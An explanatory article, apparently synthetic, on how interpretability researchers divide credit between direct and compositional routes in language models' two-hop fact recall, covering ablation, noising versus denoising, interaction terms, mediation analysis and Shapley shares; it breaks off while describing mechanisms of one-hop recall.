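# How redundancy, self-repair and interaction distort the credit given to the direct and compositional routes in two-hop recall

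## Two routes to one answer and the tools that divide the credit

Large language models store facts in their weights and retrieve them as they predict the next word. Some prompts, such as "The capital of Texas is", need one stored fact. A two-hop query needs two, and the result of the first is the starting point for the second. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic, the two-hop query "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin".

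Texas, which the prompt never mentions, is the bridge entity that links the two facts. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) treats each relation as a function, so the first hop is r₁(Dallas) = Texas, the second is r₂(Texas) = Austin, and the whole query is r₂(r₁(Dallas)).

A model can get to "Austin" in two ways. On the compositional route, it builds an internal representation of Texas, then uses it with the word "capital" to retrieve Austin. On the direct route, which many papers call a shortcut, it goes from Dallas to Austin without using Texas, perhaps because it memorised a similar sentence in training. Both routes can be active in a single forward pass, the computation that produces one next-token prediction. Lindsey and colleagues mapped the model's internal steps on the Dallas prompt and concluded that genuine two-step reasoning "coexists alongside" shortcut reasoning. A correct answer therefore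 doesn't show which route produced it, or how much each contributed.

The proportion matters, for example, when someone wants to correct a model's knowledge. Suppose Texas moved its capital to Houston and an engineer edited that one fact in the weights. The compositional route would lead from Dallas to Houston, but the direct route would still lead to Austin. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) concluded more generally in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* that if models recall complex facts whole instead of inferring them, editing the base facts will never be enough.

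### How components add up to an answer

Dividing the credit requires some knowledge of how a transformer, the network design behind these models, arrives at its output. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token position. That running vector is the residual stream. Each layer adds two things to it: the output of an attention layer, whose several heads move information from earlier positions to later ones, and the output of an MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the update at layer l as

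zₗ = zₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where z is the residual stream, a the attention output and m the MLP output. No layer overwrites the stream. A later layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its negative.

After the last layer, the model rescales the stream and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called its logit. A softmax function converts the logits to probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so researchers often track a logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus that of a chosen rival. The choice of rival determines what the difference measures. Austin minus Sacramento mostly measures whether the model has the right state, while Austin minus Houston measures whether it has the capital rather than another Texan city. A component that raised the logits of all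 Texan cities equally would contribute nothing to the difference between Austin and Houston.

Because the stream is a sum, the logits are nearly a sum too, except that the rescaling uses a divisor that depends on the whole stream. McGrath and colleagues fix the divisor at its value in the intact run, which splits the answer's logit into one term for each component that wrote to the stream. The two routes still need not add, because each component computes its output from what earlier components wrote, so a change in one term can change the others.

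### Removing a component, or transplanting one

To find out what a component contributes, an experimenter can run an ablation, or knockout, which replaces the component's output with another value while the model runs. The experimenter then compares the answer's score before and after the replacement. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, which is simple but can give later layers an input unlike any that real text produces. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over many prompts, which removes what is particular to the current prompt and keeps what is common to all of them.

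Resample ablation replaces a component's output with the output it produced on another prompt. The replacement is realistic, but the results are noisy. McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 alternative prompts and found that the ablated layer's own contribution to the answer was near zero on average but varied considerably from one replacement to the next. The choice of prompt also matters, because if the replacement for the Dallas prompt came from a question about the state containing Houston, the Texas information would survive the swap and the component that carries it would appear to do nothing.

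Activation patching pairs a clean prompt, here one about Dallas, with a corrupted one, here about Oakland, California. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two directions of patching. Noising runs the model on the Dallas prompt, inserts a component's activation from the Oakland prompt, and measures how far the model's score for Austin falls. Denoising runs the model on the Oakland prompt, inserts the component's activation from the Dallas prompt, and measures how far that score rises.

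Noising and denoising the same route can give different results because the rest of the network is processing Dallas during noising and Oakland during denoising. If either route alone is enough to produce "Austin", noising one has little effect, since the other still produces the answer, while denoising that same route is enough to restore it. If the answer needs both routes, noising one removes the answer, and denoising only one does not bring it back.

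Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the two estimates differ by an interaction term, which measures how much a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. Its size varies with the prompts. When the clean and corrupted sentences differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, noising and denoising ranked the attention heads of the small model GPT-2 almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996. The correlation was only 0.15 when the larger GPT-2 medium had to supply the right person's name and the paired prompts had less in common. Neither task involves two-hop recall, but the second correlation is low enough that a ranking of components means little unless we know whether the experimenter used noising or denoising.

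### What a component writes and what its removal costs

Ablating a component also alters the stream that every later component receives, and those components may change their own outputs in response. The total effect of the ablation is therefore a different quantity from the component's direct logit contribution. The direct contribution is what the component writes straight to the answer's logit, with every other component frozen at its original output. The total effect is the change in the output after all later components have responded.

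In an invented example, component A adds 3 units to the logit difference between Austin and Sacramento, a later component B adds 1, and everything else together adds 2. The rescaling stays fixed.

| Condition | A | B | Everything else | Logit difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | none |
| A removed, all else frozen | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| A removed, and B needed A's output | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
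| A removed, and B compensates | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

A's direct logit contribution is 3 whatever B does. The total effect of removing A is a loss of 4 if B needed A's output and a loss of 1 if B compensates (self-repair). Someone who saw only the last row would rate A a minor component, although it supplied half the logit difference in the intact model.

In real models, a layer's direct logit contribution can differ from the total effect of ablating it. McGrath and colleagues measured both at every layer of a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using one-hop prompts such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. They expected ablating a layer to lower the answer's logit by at least the layer's direct contribution, since ablation might also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller. Early layers, however, had large total effects and almost no direct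 contribution. The component that works out that Dallas is in Texas may well resemble those early layers, because the compositional route depends on it but it need not directly raise the logit for "Austin".

Papers call a component's direct logit contribution its "direct effect", a term unrelated to the direct route. A late attention head that takes in Texas and writes Austin has a large direct effect even though it belongs to the compositional route. An early component that feeds the association between Dallas and Austin belongs to the direct route, but its direct effect may be zero if later layers carry its signal to the output. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) contrasts "direct" with "compositional" processing, so the literature also uses "direct" for the route.

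### An early test of each hop

Yang and colleagues tested whether models pass through the bridge entity at all, a question that comes before how much each route contributes. They studied Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types that they assembled. In one prompt, "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the bridge is Stevie Wonder and the answer is Lula.

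For the first hop, Yang and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's own unembedding to the residual stream partway through the network. They took the residual stream at the last token of the phrase that describes the bridge ("the singer of 'Superstition'") and computed, at each layer, a log-probability for the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They used this score as a measure of internal recall and checked whether it was higher than on a prompt that pointed to someone else, either through a different song ("the singer of 'Thriller'") or through a different relation ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'").

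Yang and colleagues tested the second hop with an intervention. They scored how consistent the model's next-token distribution on the two-hop prompt was with its distribution on the one-hop prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They then calculated whether a tiny nudge to the hidden state, in the direction that most raises recall of Stevie Wonder, would increase that consistency. If it would, they counted the second hop as present. Comparing distributions instead of checking for the right answer let them include cases where the model has the wrong name for the mother, since it can still use the bridge to reach that wrong name.

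| Share of prompts that passed, at the best layer | 7B | 13B | 70B | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, different subject | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.5 |
| First hop, different relation | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.5 |
| Second hop | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.5 |

The first hop became more frequent as model size increased, but the second did not. In the 7B model, both tests succeeded on up to 46 percent of prompts when the comparison used a different subject and up to 38 percent when it used a different relation, while chance would give 25 percent. For the subject comparison, multiplying the two tests' separate success rates gives about 45 percent (0.71 × 0.64), nearly the same as the joint rate. The joint result therefore adds little evidence that the hops belong to one process, and the causal argument depends on the second-hop test.

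Results also varied widely around the averages. For 12 of the 52 types, the 70B model passed both tests on more than 64 percent of prompts in the subject comparison.

These numbers measure how often a change had the right sign, so a tiny improvement counts as much as a large one. They don't measure how much of the answer came through the bridge, and Yang and colleagues accepted that the pathway they traced might not be the one that largely determines the output. They also thought their results might be a lower bound because they examined one layer at a time, but reporting the best layer tends to raise the results.

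### What later work changed

Later experiments strengthened the case that the compositional route exists. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal representation of Texas with that of California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is hard to explain if the bridge plays no part. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) ruled out memorised answers by fine-tuning models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a natural one. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) studied puzzles where Gemma-2-27B had to infer the relation from examples in the prompt, and traced the step that determines the bridge to a very small set of attention heads.

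A compositional route can exist without working reliably. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models of between one and two billion parameters on 20 two-hop chains. The models got 119 of the 120 single hops right but only 35 of the 60 composed questions in their first phrasing, and they often gave the bridge as the answer. Twenty chains is a small sample, and one of them ran from the Eiffel Tower through France to Paris, which a model could complete without recalling France. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), earlier mechanistic studies found that higher layers often do not use a bridge that the model has correctly retrieved. That fits the weak second hop in LLaMA-2.

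Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found a starker version of this in small transformers trained from scratch on a made-up world. The training data included every individual fact, but some entities never served as the bridge in a two-hop example. On questions that used those entities as the bridge, a standard eight-layer transformer never got above 1.2 percent accuracy.

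Evidence for the direct route has also grown. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* finds both direct and compositional processing in language models, and reports that they tend to favour direct processing when a translation exists from the subject's input embedding to the answer's output embedding. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) found in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* that correct two-hop answers in fine-tuned mainstream models consistently coincide with an association from subject to answer. A rise in two-hop accuracy is therefore weak evidence of more composition.

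The logit lens now looks less reliable as a detector of the bridge. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) applied it to 1,302 facts that Qwen2.5-7B answers correctly. Across layers 8 to 26, the lens ranked the fact's object among its top ten tokens in 78 percent of cases at the point of statement, but in at most 0.1 percent at the bridge position. This does not overturn the figures from Yang and colleagues, who compared scores between prompts and did not require a high rank. But if the lens fails to show "Texas" in a network's middle layers, that is poor evidence that the compositional route is inactive.

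If both routes are real, their contributions to Austin's logit might simply add, or one might control how much the other contributes. Knocking out one route to measure its share also changes what the rest of the model computes, so the drop in the logit may not equal what that route contributed in the intact model.

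## The arithmetic of two routes and their interaction

If an experimenter could switch each route on and off separately, four runs of the model would show whether their effects add. A route is "on" when it carries what it does on the prompt about Dallas, and "off" when it carries what it would on the corrupted prompt about Oakland. Let Y be the logit difference between Austin and a rival answer.

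| Score | Compositional route | Direct route |
|---|---|---|
| Y₁₁ | on | on |
| Y₁₀ | on | off |
| Y₀₁ | off | on |
| Y₀₀ | off | off |

The joint effect of the two routes is Y₁₁ − Y₀₀. On its own, the compositional route adds Y₁₀ − Y₀₀ and the direct route adds Y₀₁ − Y₀₀. Subtracting these two separate effects from the joint effect leaves the interaction:

INT = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀

If INT is zero, the routes' effects add. A negative INT means the routes together achieve less than the sum of what each achieves alone, and a positive INT means they achieve more.

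Noising the compositional route starts from the intact model and turns that route off, so the score falls by Y₁₁ − Y₀₁. Denoising it starts with both routes off and turns it on, so the score rises by Y₁₀ − Y₀₀. The gap between the two measurements is the interaction:

(Y₁₁ − Y₀₁) − (Y₁₀ − Y₀₀) = INT

For the direct route, noising gives Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ and denoising gives Y₀₁ − Y₀₀, which also differ by INT. So the two knockout losses sum to the joint effect plus INT, while the two denoising effects sum to the joint effect minus INT. An experimenter who has only the intact score and the two single-knockout scores can't tell how large INT is, because calculating it also requires Y₀₀.

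The rest of the model must receive the same prompt in all four runs, or a change elsewhere will be mistaken for an interaction. Each switch must also not affect the other route, which is difficult when the routes share components. Later components can still respond in every run, so INT includes any self-repair.

### Four invented cases

The scores below are hypothetical. The last column gives each knockout loss divided by the joint effect, with the compositional route first. A careless reader would report these ratios as each route's "share".

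| Case | Y₁₁ | Y₁₀ | Y₀₁ | Y₀₀ | INT | Loss without compositional route | Loss without direct route | "Shares" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 60% and 40% |
| Redundant | 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | −4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10% and 10% |
| Jointly required | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | +4 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 90% and 90% |
| Competing | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 2 | −1 | 67% and −33% |

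The shares measure how much each route contributes only in the additive case. In that case, noising and denoising give the same shares, which sum to 100 percent.

In the redundant case, the knockout shares seem to leave 80 percent of the answer to some other source, but the score is zero when both routes are off. Denoising would give each route 90 percent. The jointly required case reverses this, with 90 percent for each route from knockouts and 10 percent from denoising. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells an extreme example from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and then attacks a disease together with it. Neither the drug nor the activated protein works alone, so each separate effect is zero although the treatment works.

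Dividing each loss by the sum of the two losses instead would give each route 50 percent in both the redundant and the jointly required case. The figures would look reasonable and sum to 100 percent, but they would be the same for two models that behave in opposite ways.

In the competing case, the direct route alone raises the score from 0 to 1, but adding it to the compositional route lowers the score from 4 to 3. INT is negative here, as it is in the redundant case, so its sign alone doesn't distinguish competition from redundancy, and an experimenter needs to look at the four scores.

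### Definitions from mediation analysis

Statisticians faced the same problem when they asked how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable, or mediator. For the Dallas prompt, the "treatment" is the change from Oakland to Dallas. If the compositional route is the mediator and the direct route is the only path that bypasses it, the statisticians' definitions apply here.

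Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, distinguishes two ways to hold a mediator fixed. For a controlled direct effect, the experimenter chooses the mediator's value, while for a natural direct effect, the mediator keeps the value it would have had without the treatment. In Pearl's example, a patient takes aspirin only when treated with a drug, and the drug works only when aspirin is present. The drug's natural direct effect is zero, because without the drug the patient takes no aspirin. Its controlled direct effect is not zero if the experimenter fixes aspirin at a positive dose.

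The indirect effect needs a different construction, because fixing the mediator at any value leaves the direct path open. Pearl withholds the treatment and gives the mediator the value it would have had under treatment. In the two-route design, the resulting change in the outcome is Y₁₀ − Y₀₀, the denoising effect of the compositional route. Measuring this effect in a person would require observing the same patient both treated and untreated, which is rarely feasible. It is routine with a language model, because anyone with access to the activations can run both prompts and copy values from one run into the other.

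The terminology is easy to confuse. Vaidvanathan and colleagues use "natural indirect effect" for the noising quantity, while Pearl uses it for the denoising quantity. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) traces the words "pure" and "total" to Robins and Greenland, and *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* applies each word to both direct and indirect effects.

| Quantity | Measurement | Names in the literature |
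|---|---|---|
| Y₁₁ − Y₀₁ | noising the compositional route | total indirect effect; "natural indirect effect" in Vaidvanathan and colleagues |
| Y₁₀ − Y₀₀ | denoising the compositional route | pure indirect effect; "indirect effect" in Pearl |
| Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ | noising the direct route | total direct effect |
| Y₀₁ − Y₀₀ | denoising the direct route | pure direct effect; "natural direct effect" in Pearl |

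None of these "direct effects" is a component's direct logit contribution.

*A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect* (VanderWeele, 2013) splits what researchers often treat as the indirect effect into a pure indirect effect and an interaction. For the compositional route, the knockout loss Y₁₁ − Y₀₁ is the denoising effect Y₁₀ − Y₀₀ plus the interaction, INT. The joint effect is then the sum of each route's effect alone and the interaction.

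*Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* sets out a later four-part version that lets the experimenter choose any reference value for the mediator. If that value differs from the mediator's value without treatment, a further interaction term appears. This term is zero when Oakland activations are the "off" state, but generally not under zero ablation, because the Oakland prompt does not produce a vector of zeros. Measuring the direct route while the compositional route is set to zero can therefore give a different result from measuring it while that route carries California.

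### Dividing the interaction between the routes

There is a way to get shares that always sum to 100 percent, which is to mix the two kinds of measurement. Pearl proved a relation that, in the notation of the four runs, becomes

Y₁₁ − Y₀₀ = (Y₁₀ − Y₀₀) + (Y₁₁ − Y₁₀)

This calculation turns on the compositional route first and the direct route second. The reverse order also accounts for the whole joint effect, but it credits the interaction to the compositional route instead of the direct route. In the redundant case, the compositional route gets 4.5 and the direct route 0.5 if the compositional route goes first, and the figures swap if it goes second. *Longitudinal Mediation Analysis Using Natural Effect Models* (2019) makes the same point about regression models, where the split into direct and indirect effects is not unique when the interaction coefficient is not zero.

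The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, averages over all the orders. With two routes, it gives each one its effect alone plus half the interaction:

- compositional share = (Y₁₀ − Y₀₀) + INT/2
- direct share = (Y₀₁ − Y₀₀) + INT/2

Each share is also the average of that route's noising and denoising effects.

| Case | Compositional share | Direct share |
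|---|---|---|
| Additive | 3 | 2 |
| Redundant | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Jointly required | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Competing | 3 | 0 |

The shares sum to the joint effect, and equal routes get equal credit, which is useful if someone must report one number per route. But the rule assigns the same shares to the redundant model, which answers well with either route missing, as to the jointly required model, which then fails. In the competing case it gives the direct route zero, as it would a route that does nothing, because a benefit of 1 in one run cancels a harm of 1 in another.

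The shares also depend on how the analyst divides the model into players. Suppose we count the two hops of the compositional route as separate players, and neither has any effect without the other. In the redundant case, the direct route adds 4.5 if it comes first, 4.5 if it comes second (because one hop alone adds nothing) and 0.5 if it comes last. Its average is about 3.17, or 63 percent of the joint effect, compared with 50 percent when the compositional route was a single player. The model and its behaviour are the same in both calculations. Halving the interaction is therefore a convention for allocating credit, and a Shapley share of 50 percent does not show that half of the computation ran through the bridge.

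The choice can reasonably depend on the question. *Causation, mediation and explanation*, a review of VanderWeele's work, lists several ways to combine the same basic parts, including the portion of an effect that eliminating the mediator would remove and the portion attributable to interaction. Someone who wants to know what happens if a knowledge edit disables the compositional route needs Y₁₁ − Y₀₁, which includes the interaction. If the goal is instead to describe how the model reaches its answer, dividing INT between the routes loses information.

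### Why the unit of measurement matters

Contributions that add in logits do not add in probabilities. Suppose Austin and one rival are the only possible answers, so a logit difference of Y gives Austin a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−Y)). The compositional route adds 3 to the logit difference and the direct route adds 2. With both routes off, the logit difference is 0 in one version of the example and −8 in the other.

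| Measure | Y₁₁ | Y₁₀ | Y₀₁ | Y₀₀ | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, starting at 0 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability, starting at 0 | 0.9933 | 0.9526 | 0.8808 | 0.5000 | −0.340 |
| Logit difference, starting at −8 | −3 | −5 | −6 | −8 | 0 |
| Probability, starting at −8 | 0.0474 | 0.0067 | 0.0025 | 0.0003 | +0.039 |

In the first version, the routes look redundant when measured in probabilities. Either one alone brings the probability of Austin close to 1, so the other can add little. Knocking out the compositional route removes 23 percent of the joint effect and knocking out the direct route removes 8 percent, compared with 60 and 40 percent in logits. In the second version, the same contributions look jointly required, because neither route alone raises the probability of Austin far above zero, and the interaction makes up about four fifths of the rise.

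Epidemiologists have argued for decades about how to measure interaction. In *A Tutorial on Interaction*, VanderWeele and Knol (2014) use lung cancer data in which the risk was 0.0011 with neither exposure, 0.0067 with asbestos alone, 0.0095 with smoking alone and 0.0450 with both. Together, the two exposures raised the risk by 0.0299 more than the sum of their separate effects, so the interaction is positive on the additive scale. It is negative on the multiplicative scale, because asbestos alone multiplied the baseline risk by 6.1 and smoking alone by 8.6, and the product of these is larger than the joint multiple of 40.9. If two factors both affect an outcome, they must interact on at least one of these scales, so VanderWeele and Knol consider it uninformative to say only that there is some interaction.

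The logit difference matches another measure in their tutorial, the ratio of odds ratios. With two possible answers, the logit difference is the log odds of the answer Austin, so e^INT is the joint odds ratio divided by the product of the separate ones. For the lung cancer data this ratio is 0.80, which corresponds to an INT of about −0.22.

A developer who cares how often a model answers correctly may want to use probabilities. Logits are better for studying mechanism, because components' direct contributions sum to the logits once the final divisor is fixed. If the two routes' effects don't add on the logit scale, that is evidence that something after the routes combined their signals non-linearly, or that one route changed the other.

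Changing the scale can remove some interactions but not others. In the redundant case, stretching the top of the scale could make the step from 4.5 to 5 as large as the step from 0 to 4.5, and the routes would then add. In the competing case, turning on the direct route raises the score in one run and lowers it in another. Every scale that keeps the scores in the same order preserves that reversal, so none of them can make the routes add. VanderWeele and Knol call this a qualitative or crossover interaction, and it is the safest kind to report without worrying about units.

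The choice of rival can also change the interaction. The next set of invented scores has two rivals, Sacramento and Houston. Either route alone raises Houston's score as much as both do together, perhaps because each one signals "a city in Texas".

| Score | Y₁₁ | Y₁₀ | Y₀₁ | Y₀₀ | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of Austin | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit of Sacramento | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit of Houston | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
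| Austin minus Sacramento | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Austin minus Houston | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +2 |

The interaction in a logit difference is the answer's interaction minus the rival's. The two routes' effects add when the rival is Sacramento, but have an interaction of +2 when it is Houston, all of it from Houston's logit. The two single knockouts reduce the logit difference by 3 and 2 with either rival, so an experimenter who ran only those would see no difference between the two measures.

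### Interaction as curvature

Vaidvanathan and colleagues apply the three-part decomposition to any single component of a transformer. They treat the component as one route and everything that goes around it, including the residual stream and the other heads in its layer, as the other route, which they call the bypass. The full change from the Oakland score to the Dallas score is then the sum of the component's denoising effect, the bypass's denoising effect, and INT.

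They also prove where INT comes from. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δ_B the change in the bypass. In the four runs, the residual stream just after the component takes four values, which form the corners of a parallelogram with sides δ_M and δ_B. If the score is a smooth function of the stream, then

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ is the matrix of the score's second derivatives, averaged over the parallelogram. The proof takes two steps. The effect of the component is the accumulated slope of the score as the stream moves along δ_M. INT is the change in that effect when the bypass moves by δ_B, and a change in slope is a second derivative, or curvature.

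When both routes push the same way, they look redundant if a later step levels off and jointly required if it steepens. For example, suppose a later component receives a signal of size 1 from each route and writes f(z) to the answer's logit, where z is the sum of the signals. If f(z) = 1 − e^(−z), which levels off, the output is 0.63 for either signal alone and 0.86 for both, so INT is about −0.40. If f(z) = z², which steepens, the output is 1 for either signal alone and 4 for both, so INT is +2.

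The size of INT is at most the length of δ_M times the length of δ_B times the largest curvature in the parallelogram. INT is therefore zero if either the component or the bypass does not change between prompts. It is also zero if the rest of the network responds to the two changes separately, as it does when the downstream computation is linear apart from a constant.

A real transformer is not linear, because attention, the MLPs and the rescaling are all nonlinear. The final rescaling can produce a small interaction by itself. Suppose the compositional route adds 3 to the stream in Austin's direction and the direct route adds 2. The rest of the stream is at right angles to that direction and has length 10. After division by the stream's length, Austin's share is 3/√109 = 0.287 with only the compositional route, 2/√104 = 0.196 with only the direct route, and 5/√125 = 0.447 with both. INT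 is −0.036, about 8 percent of the size of the joint effect, although neither route affected the other and no later component used their outputs. Holding the divisor constant, as McGrath and colleagues did, removes this part of the interaction.

Tests on hand-written models may give researchers false confidence in a circuit-finding method. Researchers often run these tests on transformers compiled with Tracr, a tool that turns a short program into network weights, because the right answer is then known. Tracr stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, so one signal seldom alters the effect of another. Vaidvanathan and colleagues checked 129 compiled programs and found that in 99 of them INT was below 0.00001 in size for every component and pair of inputs. A method that recovers the right components in those programs has barely been tested on interaction, so we can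 infer little about how it would divide credit in a trained model.

### Sets of components

A route consists of many components, so an experimenter usually has to knock out several at once. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the loss from noising a set equals the sum of the losses from noising each member alone, plus a cross-interaction term, xINT, for every subset of two or more members. Three components have four such terms, three for the pairs and one for the trio, and ten components have 1,013. Single-component scores include none of these terms, so their sum need not predict the loss from noising the whole set.

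For two components A and B that take the place of the two routes, the formula becomes

loss without A and B = loss without A + loss without B + xINT(A, B)

In the redundant case the joint loss is 5 and the single losses sum to 1, so xINT is +4, while INT is −4. The signs are opposite by construction because each single loss already includes INT. Their sum counts it twice, and xINT = −INT removes the extra count. A positive xINT means that each part matters more once the other is gone, and a positive INT means the opposite.

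Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured these terms in GPT-2 small, on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The score was the average logit of year endings above 32 minus the average logit of the rest. They ablated early MLPs by replacing each one's output with its mean over prompts whose starting year ended in 01, and repeated this over 1,000 prompt pairs. Ablating MLP1 lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating MLP2 lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, more than the sum of 0.891. So xINT was +0.216 and INT was −0.216. Ablating MLP2 lowered the score by 0.733 when MLP1 was already ablated, compared with 0.517 when MLP1 was intact. Using activations from individual prompts instead of the mean gave a similar xINT of +0.194.

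The interaction between components that work in series has the opposite sign. MLP0 supplies input to the three MLPs after it, and its xINT with each of them was between −0.286 and −0.391. Removing MLP0 had already taken away part of the input the later MLPs use, so removing one of them as well did less damage than removing it alone.

The two hops of the compositional route should behave like such a chain. If that route contributes 3 and each hop is useless without the other, ablating either the step that recalls Texas or the step that retrieves the capital removes the full 3. Adding the two losses would credit the route with 6. Estimating the route's contribution therefore requires treating both hops as one set and measuring a single loss for the pair.

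### How far noising and denoising disagree in practice

Noising and denoising do not consistently rank components in the same order, so interaction is more than a minor concern. Vaidvanathan and colleagues computed rank correlations between the two methods over all attention heads, where 1 means perfect agreement, and the values vary widely with the task and the model.

| Model | Task | Change between clean and corrupted prompt | Rank correlation |
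|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Subject-verb agreement | one word, singular or plural | 0.996 |
| GPT-2 small | Naming the right person | names swapped | 0.919 |
| GPT-2 small | Gender bias | pronoun or similar cue | 0.603 |
| GPT-2 small | Choosing a later year | starting year | 0.513 |
| GPT-2 small | Naming the right person | all names replaced | 0.509 |
| GPT-2 medium | Naming the right person | all names replaced | 0.15 |
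| GPT-2 XL | Choosing a later year | starting year | 0.10 |

The two GPT-2 small results on naming the right person are the most informative comparison because they share a model and a task. Changing only the corrupted prompts lowered the correlation from 0.919 to 0.509. This fits the curvature result, since a larger difference between prompts allows a larger δ_M and δ_B. In the same task, INT for six heads grew roughly in proportion to how far the experimenters moved each head's activation from its clean value toward its corrupted value.

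A rank correlation over all heads may exaggerate the practical problem, because many heads have almost no effect on a given task and their order can change without altering the account of the mechanism. But important heads also changed rank. In GPT-2 small, for example, the head that ranked first of 144 by denoising on the naming task ranked twelfth by noising.

Using similar prompts doesn't solve the problem by itself. Swapping the names keeps INT small, but it also leaves the repeated name in place, so heads that detect the repetition show little effect. Two-hop experiments face the same tradeoff. Replacing Dallas with Houston would keep interactions small, but it would leave the bridge, Texas, unchanged. Replacing Dallas with Oakland changes the subject, the bridge and the answer together. Vaidvanathan and colleagues did not test two-hop recall, so the size of INT for the Dallas and Oakland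 prompts can't be inferred from their correlations and must be measured with all four runs.

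## When the contributions of the routes add

In the simplest account of two-hop recall, each route writes its own evidence for "Austin" into the residual stream, and the final logit is the sum of these contributions. This is plausible because a transformer's components add their outputs to the stream.

### The logit as a sum

Applying the update rule layer by layer gives the final stream as the initial embedding z₀ plus everything that the attention layers and MLPs wrote:

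z_L = z₀ + Σ aₗ + Σ mₗ

Let u be the column of the unembedding matrix for "Austin" and σ the divisor in the final rescaling. Many models also subtract the stream's mean and multiply by learned weights at this step, but both operations are linear, so u can absorb them. Apart from a constant, the logit is then

logit(Austin) = u·z_L / σ = u·z₀/σ + Σ u·aₗ/σ + Σ u·mₗ/σ

If σ is fixed at its intact value, each term depends on the output of only one component. The logit difference between Austin and Sacramento has the same form, with u replaced by the difference between their columns.

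The attention terms can be split further, because a head's output is the sum of Aₖvₖ over the positions k that it can attend to. Aₖ is the share of the head's attention that goes to position k, and vₖ is what the head would output if it attended only to that position. An analyst can therefore credit part of a head's contribution to the word "Dallas" and part to the word "capital".

The equation holds for every transformer, including one whose routes interact strongly. In the following invented model, the direct route writes 2 units towards Austin only when the Texas signal is absent.

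| Run | Compositional route writes | Direct route writes | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Direct route off | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Compositional route off | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Both off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions sum to the logit difference in every row, yet INT is −2. Splitting the logit in a single run measures what each component wrote in that run, not what it would have written if the other route had been off.

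### Four mechanisms in one-hop recall

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, argue that language models recall single facts mainly by addition. They call a model's output additive if it meets three conditions:

- Several components independently raise the right answer's mean-centred logit, which is its logit minus the average over the vocabulary.
- These components differ meaningfully in which other tokens they raise.
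- Their contributions reinforce each other on the right answer, even if it is not the top token for each component alone.

They illustrate the idea with a model that must recognise multiples of 6. One circuit adds 1 to the logit for "true" if the number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a bias sets the threshold at 1.5. Neither circuit can do the task alone, but their contributions to the logit still add exactly. For a multiple of 6, they total 2 with both circuits, 1 with only one and 0 with neither, so INT is zero. If we scored only whether the model answers "true", the score would be 1 with both circuits and 0 otherwise, so INT would be 1.

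The main experiments used the open model Pythia-2.8b and roughly a hundred hand-written prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Chughtai and colleagues kept only prompts where the right answer was among the model's top ten tokens, and it was usually first. For each prompt, they also listed other facts about the subject (Rome, for the Colosseum) and other possible answers to the relation (Spain, for "country"). They measured how much each component contributed to the model's output for each listed token, and split each head's contribution into the part that came from the subject's tokens in the prompt and the part that came from the relation's tokens.

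They found four mechanisms acting at the last token of the prompt.

**Subject heads** get more than ten times as much of their contribution from the subject as from the relation. They write facts about the subject whether or not those facts answer the prompt. For example, one subject head writes "basketball" when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of".

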